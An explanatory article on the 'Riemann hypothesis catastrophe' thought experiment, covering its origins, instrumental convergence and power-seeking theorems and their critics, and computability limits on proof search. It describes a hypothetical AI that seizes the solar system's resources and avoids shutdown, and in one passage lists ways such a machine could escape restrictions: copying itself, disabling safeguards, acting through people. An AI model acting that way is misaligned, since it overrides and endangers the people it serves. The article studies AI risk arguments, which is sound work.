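# The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe and the goals that reward endless computation

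## What is the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, and who first described it?

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Someone asks a very capable AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. The AI works out that more computers would raise its chance of success, and it can build them. It keeps building until it has turned the Earth, or in most versions the whole solar system, into one large computer. This kills everyone, including the person who asked, though the AI may well arrive at a correct answer.

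Writers on AI safety use the story to argue that a harmless goal can still be dangerous if the system pursuing it is powerful enough and nothing in the goal limits the means. *Compute* is computing work, which engineers measure in operations, chip-hours, energy or money. *Computronium* is hypothetical matter arranged to do as much computing as physics allows. The word dates to 1991 and comes from Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had in mind a kind of programmable matter. A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. In the story, answering the mathematical question is the final goal, and obtaining computers is an instrumental goal.

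The AI in the story is also usually a *maximiser*, an agent that picks whichever plan has the highest expected score, however small the gain over the next best. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. One plan needs a building full of computers and has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while another needs a continent full of them and has a 99.99 per cent chance. A maximiser picks the second plan, because using more computers doesn't lower the score. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to acquire resources in this way.

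### The mathematical question

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, in a paper on how many primes there are below a given number. He studied the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. Leonhard Euler had already shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, which connects the function to the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis states that this real part is always exactly 1/2. Riemann's formula for the number of primes up to *x* combines a smooth estimate with a correction for every zero. Each correction from a nontrivial zero is a wave whose height grows roughly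 as *x* raised to the real part of that zero. If every such real part is 1/2, the true count never differs from the estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. Below one million, for example, there are 78,498 primes and the smooth estimate is about 78,628, a gap of 130, while the square root is 1,000. The hypothesis now has a computer-checked proof, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and published in November 2026.

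All the versions of the catastrophe described here are older than that proof. When they were written, everyone who had tried to settle the hypothesis had failed, and nobody could tell how much work an answer would take.

### Minsky's remark

People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, based on one sentence in the second edition (2003) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In a section on the ethics and risks of AI, Russell and Norvig credit Minsky with the thought that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis could end up "taking over all the resources of Earth" to build itself stronger supercomputers. The sentence includes no date and no title of a work by Minsky. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared,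 is more cautiously worded. It says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky in a slightly different phrasing, but does not include that phrasing.

No known text by Minsky contains the example. The natural place to look is Minsky (1984), *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, which warns about machines that pursue goals. Minsky expected people to stop writing programs step by step and instead tell computers what they wanted, leaving the method to the machine. He argued that the wider the range of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that we may find out the servant has misread our goals only when it is too late to turn back. His examples are Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". He added that people are often unclear about their own goals, so better ways of expressing them would not remove the problem.

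Minsky called it the ultimate risk when people design goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought a slight accident of careless design would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. This is close to the Riemann story but lacks its distinctive step, in which the AI grows because growth helps it work on a mathematical problem. Minsky's programs grow because somebody has built them to. His illustrations also come from fiction about machines whose aims involve people, such as the robots of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, who protect humans from themselves, and HAL, the ship's computer that decides its crew cannot appreciate the mission. Neither the revised web text nor the shorter "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue mentions the Riemann hypothesis.

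So the attribution to Minsky rests on Russell and Norvig's word. They were well placed to know, and a remark made in a lecture or over dinner could easily survive only as a secondhand report. It is reasonable to describe the idea as reportedly Minsky's.

The LessWrong entry links the catastrophe to James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), which opens with a construction job on the Moon. Asked to clear a ridge quickly, a computer network bombards it with material from a launching device and nearly kills the people at the site. As in the Riemann case, the request is harmless and the network has no goal of harming anyone. Unlike in the Riemann case, the network uses existing equipment and has no reason to acquire more.

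### From a blunder to a badly chosen goal

The scenario's name dates back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length study of how to design an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky wrote it at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He did not present the story as his own invention. Early in the book, he treats it as the kind of objection a sceptic raises to any one-paragraph definition of friendly behaviour, and he later introduces it as a variant of one of the failures people most often asked him about. The story was therefore already circulating by June 2001, which is consistent with Minsky having told it earlier but does not prove that he did.

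Yudkowsky calls the error a "subgoal stomp", meaning a subgoal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve. He compares it to putting your shoes on before your socks. In his main version, the AI has a decent final goal and works on the Riemann hypothesis only because it tries to fulfil people's requests and somebody asked for a proof. Converting the solar system into computronium helps with the proof but destroys nearly everything the AI was meant to look after, probably including the person who asked.

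Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In the first, an AI with good goals might fail to look far enough ahead. He thought this was unlikely to end in disaster, for several reasons. A crude check, such as estimating how many grams of matter an action would affect, could prompt the AI to examine the consequences more carefully. An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would also be clever enough to notice that doing so is unfriendly. And smaller mistakes of the same type would show up in the laboratory first.

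The other way is for the designers to make solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". The designers would be giving the AI, as an end, something they want as a means, and the context would be lost. A person who asks for a proof assumes people will be alive to read it, and doesn't want it enough to kill six billion people.

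His reassurances cover only the first way. A clever AI will notice that people object to the conversion of the solar system, but this will affect what it does only if its goal gives some weight to their objections. Yudkowsky was aware of this, and a few pages later he lists converting human bodies into computronium among the subgoals that many different final goals would share. He writes that the gain from converting everything might be extremely small, but an AI would still want it if its goals took no account of how things are currently arranged.

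Later authors kept the badly chosen goal without the well-meaning AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the case in "Existential Risks" (2002), a survey of ways humanity might end, under the heading of badly programmed superintelligence. His example of a programming mistake is giving a subgoal the status of a supergoal, which is Yudkowsky's second route. In his scenario, we tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom does not specify the problem in this paper.

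Nick Bostrom discusses the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the scenario to a wide readership. He uses it as an example of *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and, as a side effect, humanity loses any good future it might have had. He distinguishes this from *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies the letter of a goal in a way its makers would hate, such as paralysing people's faces into smiles when asked to make them smile. The stories of Faust and the Monkey's Paw are closer to perverse instantiation. The Riemann case differs because the makers get exactly the answer they wanted, and all the damage comes from the equipment used to find it.

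| Version | The task | What the AI takes | The diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as Russell and Norvig report him (2003) | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | The resources of Earth | None given |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | All matter in the solar system | A subgoal overrides the goal it served |
| Bostrom (2002) | Solve a mathematical problem | All matter in the solar system | A subgoal raised to a supergoal |
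| Bostrom (2014) | Evaluate the Riemann hypothesis | The solar system | Infrastructure profusion |
| LessWrong (2020 revision) | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | All matter in the solar system | Subgoal stomp, among others |

The choice among the verbs in the second column matters for an AI that takes its goal literally, though the authors probably did not weigh it. The LessWrong entry used "solve" until an editor changed it to "prove". "Solve" is the loosest of the three, and on a natural reading either a proof or a disproof would do. "Prove" rules out a disproof. If the hypothesis had been false, a single zero in the wrong place would have settled the question for mathematicians, but an AI told to prove it would have had to count that discovery as a failure and might have kept looking for a proof that does not exist. We now know that a proof exists, but nobody could have promised that when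 the LessWrong editor made the change. An AI told to "evaluate" the hypothesis could finish with a verdict of either true or false, but because a verdict can be more or less certain, it could still use more compute to make sure.

### Why a question in mathematics, and why not paperclips

The goal in this example is harmless and limited, so if a catastrophe follows, the cause has to lie in how the AI pursues that goal. An AI that ran an army or a chemical works could do harm because its job was harmful, whereas a proof harms nobody and the people who want one pose little threat. The request is also for one answer to one question, not for as much of something as possible.

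This also separates the case from the better-known paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. That AI aims to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclips and paperclip factories. Paperclips are made of matter and no number of them is enough, so the demand for matter follows directly from the goal. The product in the Riemann case is information, which would fit on a disk. The planet-sized hardware is only a means, and the AI would have no use for it if a laptop gave it the same chance of success. The Riemann case therefore assumes that more hardware keeps improving the AI's chances. The paperclip case doesn't need that assumption, so a critic can accept it and still reject the Riemann case.

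Neither machine aims to rule people. Popular fiction about dangerous computers is mostly about power over people, and the title character of D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, another of Minsky's examples, takes control of humanity for humanity's own good. The goal of the AI in the Riemann story doesn't concern how people live, but the AI needs electricity, metal, space for its machines and a way to cool them, and people need most of the same things to stay alive. In Bostrom's 2014 version, the AI eventually uses the atoms in everyone's bodies too, even those of people who had cared about the answer, as material for its work.

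## Why would a machine asked for a proof want more computers?

The machine in the story seeks more computers because they raise its expected score. As before, a proof scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If P(*C*) is the chance that the machine finds a proof using an amount of compute *C*, its expected score is 1 × P(*C*) + 0 × (1 − P(*C*)) = P(*C*). Suppose P(*C*) rises whenever *C* rises, and using more compute never lowers the score. Then of any two plans, the one that uses more compute has the higher expected score, so the best plan uses all the compute the machine can get.

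The size of the reward for the proof doesn't affect which plan the machine chooses. If the designers made the proof worth 1,000 points, or a thousandth of a point, every plan's expected score would change by the same factor and the plans would keep their order. A smaller reward wouldn't lead the machine to seek fewer computers, because its score counts nothing else that could outweigh the proof.

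### An illustrative curve

Nobody knows the true P(*C*) for a hard open problem. The curve below is invented, and its only purpose is to show how the argument behaves when returns fall steeply:

P(*C*) = 1 − (1 + *C*/*C*₀)^(−0.1)

Here *C*₀ is one gigawatt-year, the energy that a one-gigawatt data centre uses in a year.

| Compute (gigawatt-years) | Chance of a proof | Added chance from one more gigawatt-year |
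|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.00005 |
| 1 million | 75% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 billion | 90% | 10⁻¹² |
| 4 × 10¹⁷ | 98% | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

A million gigawatt-years is about three centuries of the world's present electricity output, and the energy in the last row is roughly what the Sun gives off in a year. On this curve, halving the chance of failure takes about a thousand times as much compute. Most people would give up somewhere in the upper rows, but a maximiser continues past the bottom one because every number in the third column is greater than zero.

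### The conditions

The first condition is that using compute doesn't lower the machine's score. Suppose instead that each gigawatt-year subtracts a millionth of a point. The machine then gains from more compute only while each extra gigawatt-year raises the chance of a proof by more than a millionth. On the illustrative curve, it stops at about 35,000 gigawatt-years, with a 65 per cent chance of success. If the penalty is a trillionth of a point, it stops at ten billion gigawatt-years, which is more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in fifty years. On this curve, any fixed penalty per gigawatt-year eventually stops the machine from seeking more compute, but a very small one does so too late to help anybody.

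A deadline would also limit how far the machine expands. Suppose a proof counts only if it arrives within a year. If the machine stops work for six months to build more computers, it gains only if it has more than twice its original capacity for the remaining six. It might still expand, but it wouldn't have time to turn a solar system into hardware. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a simpler case, in which an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Any detour to gather resources would delay the milk.

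Asking for speed doesn't always make a goal safer, though. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes a scenario from Stuart Russell in which people ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The AI gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

With no deadline, the machine could also wait. One gigawatt for a million years supplies as much energy as a million gigawatts for one year, so a machine that waited could leave everyone else's property alone for a very long time. But somebody might switch it off, and the Sun will last only about another five billion years. On the illustrative curve, one gigawatt over that whole period gives an 89 per cent chance of a proof, while a single year of the Sun's full output gives 98 per cent, so a maximiser would still choose the Sun's full output.

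The argument also needs P(*C*) to keep rising. If checking a finite list of cases would settle the question, the chance of success reaches 1 at the end of the list. If the machine's methods can't solve the problem, the chance may level off at 40 per cent, or at zero. Once the chance stops rising, more computers don't improve it, and the machine has no reason to turn a planet into computers if a server room is enough. Whether the chance stops rising when the machine finds a proof depends on whether the machine still assigns some probability to an error in the proof.

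The machine must also be able to get more computers. A program that lists possible proofs one after another has the right kind of goal, and more compute improves its chances, but none of its actions would get it another computer. The machine in the story has to treat its own hardware as something it can change, make long plans, and carry them out against resistance. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes four ways such a machine could respond to restrictions. It could act through people or organisations, copy itself elsewhere, disable the physical safeguards, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen. All four are possible because the restrictions are part of the same world as the machine. The paper assumes an arbitrarily powerful agent and takes no position on whether anyone could build one.

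Finally, trying to acquire the computers must not put the goal at too much risk. Suppose that if the machine tries to seize them and fails, people switch it off before it has proved anything. A machine that otherwise expects to use one gigawatt-year has a 7 per cent chance of a proof. Seizing a million gigawatt-years would raise that to 75 per cent, so the attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about 9 per cent of the time. A machine that already has a million gigawatt-years should try for the Sun's yearly output only if its chance of getting it exceeds about 76 per cent. A machine with a better chance of a proof therefore has more reason to be cautious, unless it can use up its own computers first. If it has done that without finding a proof, being switched off no longer reduces its chance of finding one.

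These conditions assume that the machine still wants a proof once the computers are ready. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality in choosing means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a machine could give up on proving the Riemann hypothesis halfway through the conversion without an error in reasoning. This is a gap in the argument, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to give up early.

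### From one goal to most goals

Writers on AI safety argue that nearly any goal would have a similar result, so a designer could not avoid the problem just by never giving a powerful machine such a narrow goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have several "drives", including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He reasoned that systems which pursue goals will try to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. They will then act roughly like the rational agents of economic theory, and he derived the drives from this behavior. In the proof example, a charge for compute would be one way to counteract the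 drive to acquire resources.

*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its usual form in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for so many ends. Acquiring matter and energy is the obvious candidate for such a goal. Their uses include extra hardware, backups and protection (LessWrong Wiki, *Basic AI drives*), which an agent could want whether or not its final goal had anything to do with mathematics.

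Sharadin (2024) points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis depends on what it means for a resource to promote a goal. One possible definition is that the resource raises the probability of achieving the goal. This definition fits the proof machine by construction, since the machine's expected score is a probability. It is much harder to apply to goals such as living well or running a good hospital.

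Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) made the first attempt to prove something of this kind. Their model divides a toy universe into regions, and an agent can move resources between them. An agent with no preference about what happens in one region, such as the one where people live, will still strip it of resources if it gets more out than it puts in and can use the surplus elsewhere. The theorem requires both that surplus and true indifference to the region.

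The best-known results come from Alexander Turner and four co-authors, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. There are finitely many states, and the agent follows the best possible policy. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values the next step compared with the present one. As Thorstad restates their definition, the power of a state *s* is

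(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [best total reward obtainable from *s* − reward in *s* itself]

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, so a state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different goals.

A small example shows how the proofs work. An agent can shut down for good, or enter a room and stay in either of two places there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three end states. An agent that cares about the long run enters the room under four of these assignments, because the best state is there, and shuts down under the other two. Turner and his co-authors proved a general version. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach by any other action. If the first region contains a relabelled copy of everything available in the second, then at least as many shufflings of the rewards favour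 the first action as favour the second.

Shutdown leaves an agent in one state forever, so it usually loses such comparisons. These theorems don't mention computers or territory, but Turner and his co-authors conjectured from their results on shutdown that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the results to a wide range of decision procedures that fall short of optimal. He also showed that as the power at stake grows, a greater proportion of an agent's possible settings lead it to seek power.

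These models differ considerably from the Riemann story. Kovarik and colleagues list what a model would need in order to test the argument that badly specified goals lead to extinction. The agent must be able to dismantle almost any part of its surroundings, some outcomes must represent human extinction, and there must be realistic ways to get around any restrictions. For a rigorous result, experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. Simple Markov decision processes meet this last requirement, but a model in which an agent chooses between a room and a shutdown state contains nothing to dismantle and no people to harm. Each addition that makes the model more realistic also makes the mathematics harder, and Kovarik and colleagues think a formal answer may be out of reach.

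### Is it really true of most goals?

Gallow first objects to the inference that an agent will pursue a resource because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He warns that saying an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources can mean either that they would be useful to it or that it will pursue them. The first is easy to show, but predicting what the AI will do also requires knowing the drawbacks and risks of pursuing them, and its other options. He doesn't accept that the drawbacks must be small for a superintelligence, since a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, and we can't infer what that will be from the orthogonality thesis.

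Gallow then tests the general thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw favours no outcome over any other, and how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the rest. Given any two plans, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's computers and the other is to dance the Macarena.

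With three or more options, some biases appear. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. It is also more likely to keep its current desires and to pick options that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival. He points out that even a bias towards later choices could lead an agent to play Russian roulette, if each round it survives gives it another decision and the safe option ends the game.

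Despite the result for pairs of plans, the general thesis could still be true if acquiring resources opens up more plans than it closes off. Suppose an agent has a hundred plans, each equally likely to come out best, and ninety-nine of them begin with gathering resources. There is a 99 per cent chance that the agent begins by gathering resources, although none of the ninety-nine beats the remaining plan more than half the time. In Gallow's similar example of later choices, an agent sees a series of prizes and may take one, which ends the game. It will probably let the first prize go, because most of its possible plans involve waiting. Whether acquisition opens up more plans than it closes off depends on the world and on how we count plans, and we can't settle it by assuming random desires. When readers challenged a draft of the paper online, Gallow said the place to object was his way of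 spreading probability over desires, and he asked critics which distribution they would use instead.

None of this affects the proof machine much, because its goal isn't random. Its goal is a proof, and it is indifferent to everything else, including how it spends its time. Gallow allows that an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take humanity's atoms. An agent that scores only the result has no such preference. His point about drawbacks and risks does apply to it, and that point is equivalent to the conditions on the score and on dangerous acquisition.

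Thorstad accepts that some things, such as power, are useful for many goals. He separates this from the claim that agents will pursue them, and from a much stronger claim he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of agents would pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. The proof machine has only one goal, so it has no other concern to weigh against the gain. It is unclear how many future systems will resemble it, and Thorstad thinks the usual evidence doesn't show that many will. In his view, known cases of misplaced goals, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the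 chests they open, involve much milder failures and often very simple systems.

Thorstad also attacks the theorems directly. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can only count sheep. Once Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it, so this easy fix would remove the danger. If someone replies that a clever agent would see that those states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. Thorstad adds that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards, because it acts on the rewards it has. He values helping an old lady across the street and is horrified by the thought of robbing her. Somebody could swap those two values on paper, but that doesn't mean he was close to becoming a robber.

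Dreamland is a serious problem for an argument that counts states, but it wouldn't stop the proof machine from seeking more computers. There is no proof in Dreamland, so going there scores zero however many states it contains. The Riemann case depends on how one particular goal relates to compute, so it would hold even if every theorem about most goals turned out to be irrelevant, though it would then be a warning about a narrower class of machines.

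### Would the machine trust its own helpers?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) asks whether taking over the world would be in such a machine's interest. He writes about the paperclip maximiser, but most of his reasoning applies here too. He uses a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. In this economy, an AI ends up with all the resources if it is stronger than every human and still gains something from the last unit. The second requirement matches the condition that P(*C*) keeps rising.

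Gans then assumes that the AI must use resources to become stronger. Each increase in strength lets it take the resources of any agents it can now overpower. It ends up overpowering every agent if, at each step, the next agent's resources are worth more than those needed for the extra strength. To get that far, it must also take enough from weaker agents to build the strength to overpower stronger ones.

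His main argument adds the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI, keep whatever it seized and take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas it could have made some without the specialist. So it never switches the specialist on, for the same reason that people hesitate to switch on an AI they can't control. It may still create research AIs, which gather no power, and it gets its resources through voluntary trade.

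Gans doubts that the first AI could solve this by writing a better contract that tells its specialist to hand over the proceeds. The specialist could never be certain it had enough power to do its job, so it would keep using resources that the first AI wanted. He says the danger would return if an AI could improve itself while binding its later versions to the original goal, but that his model can't determine whether this is possible.

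For a proof machine, this exception looks like the natural design. The machine needs more computers running the same program, not a helper that values power, and a proof found by one copy satisfies the goal of all the others. By Gans's definition, a control problem requires the creator and the creation to have different interests, and exact copies with the goal of proving the same theorem have the same interests. His argument is stronger if the machine has to train new and more capable systems, because it would then face the same uncertainty about their goals that its designers faced about its own. In that case, it might settle for less compute than it could get, or use the first of its extra compute to study how to control a successor.

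### Wouldn't it know better?

Many people first react to the story by thinking that a machine able to rebuild the solar system must be able to understand a request. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed this into a detailed objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) and in later online debates. He argues that disaster stories like this one assume an AI that can't use context when it judges its plans, and that such an AI would be too stupid to be dangerous.

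Loosemore has in mind an AI that judges plans much as people interpret a scene. People combine many small clues until nearly all of them support one interpretation, and they immediately notice a clue that clashes badly with the rest. He calls such clues weak constraints because no single one has to hold. The AI would compare a plan for converting the Earth with thousands of facts about why people want proofs and what they would object to. The plan would pass only if most of those constraints failed independently at the same time. Since the story is supposed to be about designers who did their best, he thinks it should assume a design of this kind.

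The standard reply is that a machine can know what somebody meant without being motivated by it, which is also why Yudkowsky's reassurances don't cover a badly chosen goal. Turner applies this point to Minsky's theorem prover, which would be less likely to find a proof if it left resources to people. If it correctly predicted that people would disapprove, it would use that prediction mainly to anticipate who would try to stop it.

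People understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but many use contraception anyway, since the desire's origin isn't what they care about. Similarly, a machine could accurately describe what its designers had intended and still continue with its plan.

This answers the claim that intelligence alone would prevent the disaster, but it doesn't show that Loosemore's design would fail. Thousands of constraints about human wishes would help if breaking them lowered a plan's score, and he proposes an AI that chooses plans this way. The dispute is partly about which machines people will build. His opponents doubt that designers would get the constraints right, because people disagree about what is acceptable and some sincerely hold terrible views.

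Thorstad offers newer evidence on Loosemore's side. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said that its purpose would be to save lives without causing needless harm. The example shows that a system can now take a request in ordinary language and fill in much of what the speaker left out, so designers are no longer limited to crude formulas. But it is weak evidence about motives. A machine with the single goal in Minsky's example could give the same answer if reassuring people helped it pursue that goal, and a chatbot can condemn a plan in conversation without having to give anything up.

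Turner also expects the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI the sole objective of proving a conjecture. He answers that the example isn't special, because most objectives would reward taking power and resources. The distinction between knowing and caring doesn't show that most objectives would do this, and Gallow and Thorstad dispute the claim.

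## Can a theorem prover know when it has computed enough?

The proof machine would have no use for more computers if it could determine that further search was pointless or be certain that it already had a correct proof. Results in logic from the 1930s show that no general method can determine when a search is pointless. Even after the machine finds a proof, it may still assign some probability to a mistake in it.

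### Searching without a limit

A formal proof is a finite string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program can check it mechanically. A simple way to search for a proof is to have the program list every string of one symbol, then every string of two symbols, and so on, and check whether each one proves the statement. The program halts after finitely many steps if a proof exists, and runs for ever if none does. Until it halts, someone watching can't tell whether a proof exists.

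The list of possible proofs of any fixed length is finite. In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, quoted in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of length *n*, and asked how fast its running time must grow with *n*. If the growth were only linear or quadratic, he thought machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Checking every possible string is far slower. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100, and extending the search by one symbol takes about 100 times as much compute.

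Suppose a program could calculate, from the length of a statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. The program could then check every string up to that length and stop. If it had found no proof, none would exist, so the program could decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Any limit that a program calculates from a statement's length will therefore be too short for at least one provable statement.

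Turing's result depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Any method that works for some programs will fail for others (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The usual proof starts by assuming that a program H always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's code, uses H to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own code, and does the opposite. When D receives its own code, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. Halting and provability are connected because a record of a program's steps proves that it halted. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, anyone who could decide which statements have proofs could also decide which programs halt.

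### A stopping time that nobody can calculate in general

For programs of a given size, there is a point after which any program still running will never stop. Researchers usually study this with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine has a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape.

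The Busy Beaver values for two, three and four states are 6, 21 and 107. The value for five states is 47,176,870, so a five-state machine that is still running after that many steps will run for ever. To establish this, the bbchallenge collaboration had to analyse 181,385,789 machines, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). The value for six states is unknown, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that 797 six-state machines were still unresolved at the end of September 2026, counting equivalent machines once. No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The values also grow faster than any sequence a program can compute.

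Antihydra, one of the unresolved machines, shows that even a machine with simple rules can make the halting question hard. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reduces its behaviour to a few rules for a pair of numbers that starts at (0, 4). If the second number is even, the first goes up by 2, and if it is odd, the first goes down by 1. The second number grows by about half each time. The pairs run (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), and the machine halts only if the first number is 0 when the second is odd. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the first number tends to rise, so the machine probably never halts, but nobody has proved this. An AI that scored a point for seeing Antihydra halt could keep running it for ever, because its chance of success would be tiny but never zero.

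### A program that halts only if the hypothesis is false

The Riemann hypothesis is also equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. This isn't obvious from its usual statement, which concerns infinitely many zeros with complex coordinates, but mathematicians have found equivalent statements about whole numbers. Mishra and Sarkar (2026), in *A finite arithmetic form of Robin's inequality*, work with one that Guy Robin proved equivalent to the hypothesis in 1984. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the numbers that divide *n*, including 1 and *n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if

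σ(*n*) < *e*^γ × *n* × ln ln *n* for every *n* greater than 5040,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *e*^γ is a constant, about 1.781. For 5040 itself, the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878, so it holds.

A program can test 5041, 5042 and so on, and halt at the first number that breaks the inequality, which would disprove the hypothesis. It can skip most numbers, because the smallest exception would have to be *superabundant*, meaning that its σ(*n*)/*n* is larger than that of any smaller number. But there are infinitely many superabundant numbers, so the program will run for ever if the hypothesis is true.

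People have competed to write such a program as the smallest Turing machine they can. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (Tristan Stérin and Damien Woods, 2021) mentions an early version with 5,372 states. In 2016, *Three announcements*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported a 744-state machine that he had built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear. At the end of October 2026, the smallest machine in BusyBeaverWiki's list *Cryptids* had 95 states. Google DeepMind had published it that month, and the list marked it as not independently verified. The next smallest, from a preprint Joseph Shunia released on 23 September, had 120 states.

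These sizes measure how briefly someone can state the problem, not how long a machine would take to settle it. In principle, a prover given BB(95) could run the 95-state machine for that many steps, and if the machine hadn't halted by then, the hypothesis would be true. In practice, the number would be far too large to count to, and there may be no way to learn it. In October 2026, Vladimir Reshetnikov published a 215-state machine that halts only if ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that Reshetnikov's machine runs for ever, and it can't prove the value of BB(215) either. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC can't determine even BB(20), in which case it can't determine BB(95) either.

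### Why nobody could rule out an endless search

Suppose an AI working before 2026 had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and an exception to Robin's inequality at the same time. If the hypothesis was false, the AI would eventually have found an exception, and the calculation for that number would have disproved the hypothesis. If the hypothesis was true and provable from the AI's axioms, the AI would eventually have found a proof. The search would have been endless only if the hypothesis was true but unprovable from those axioms.

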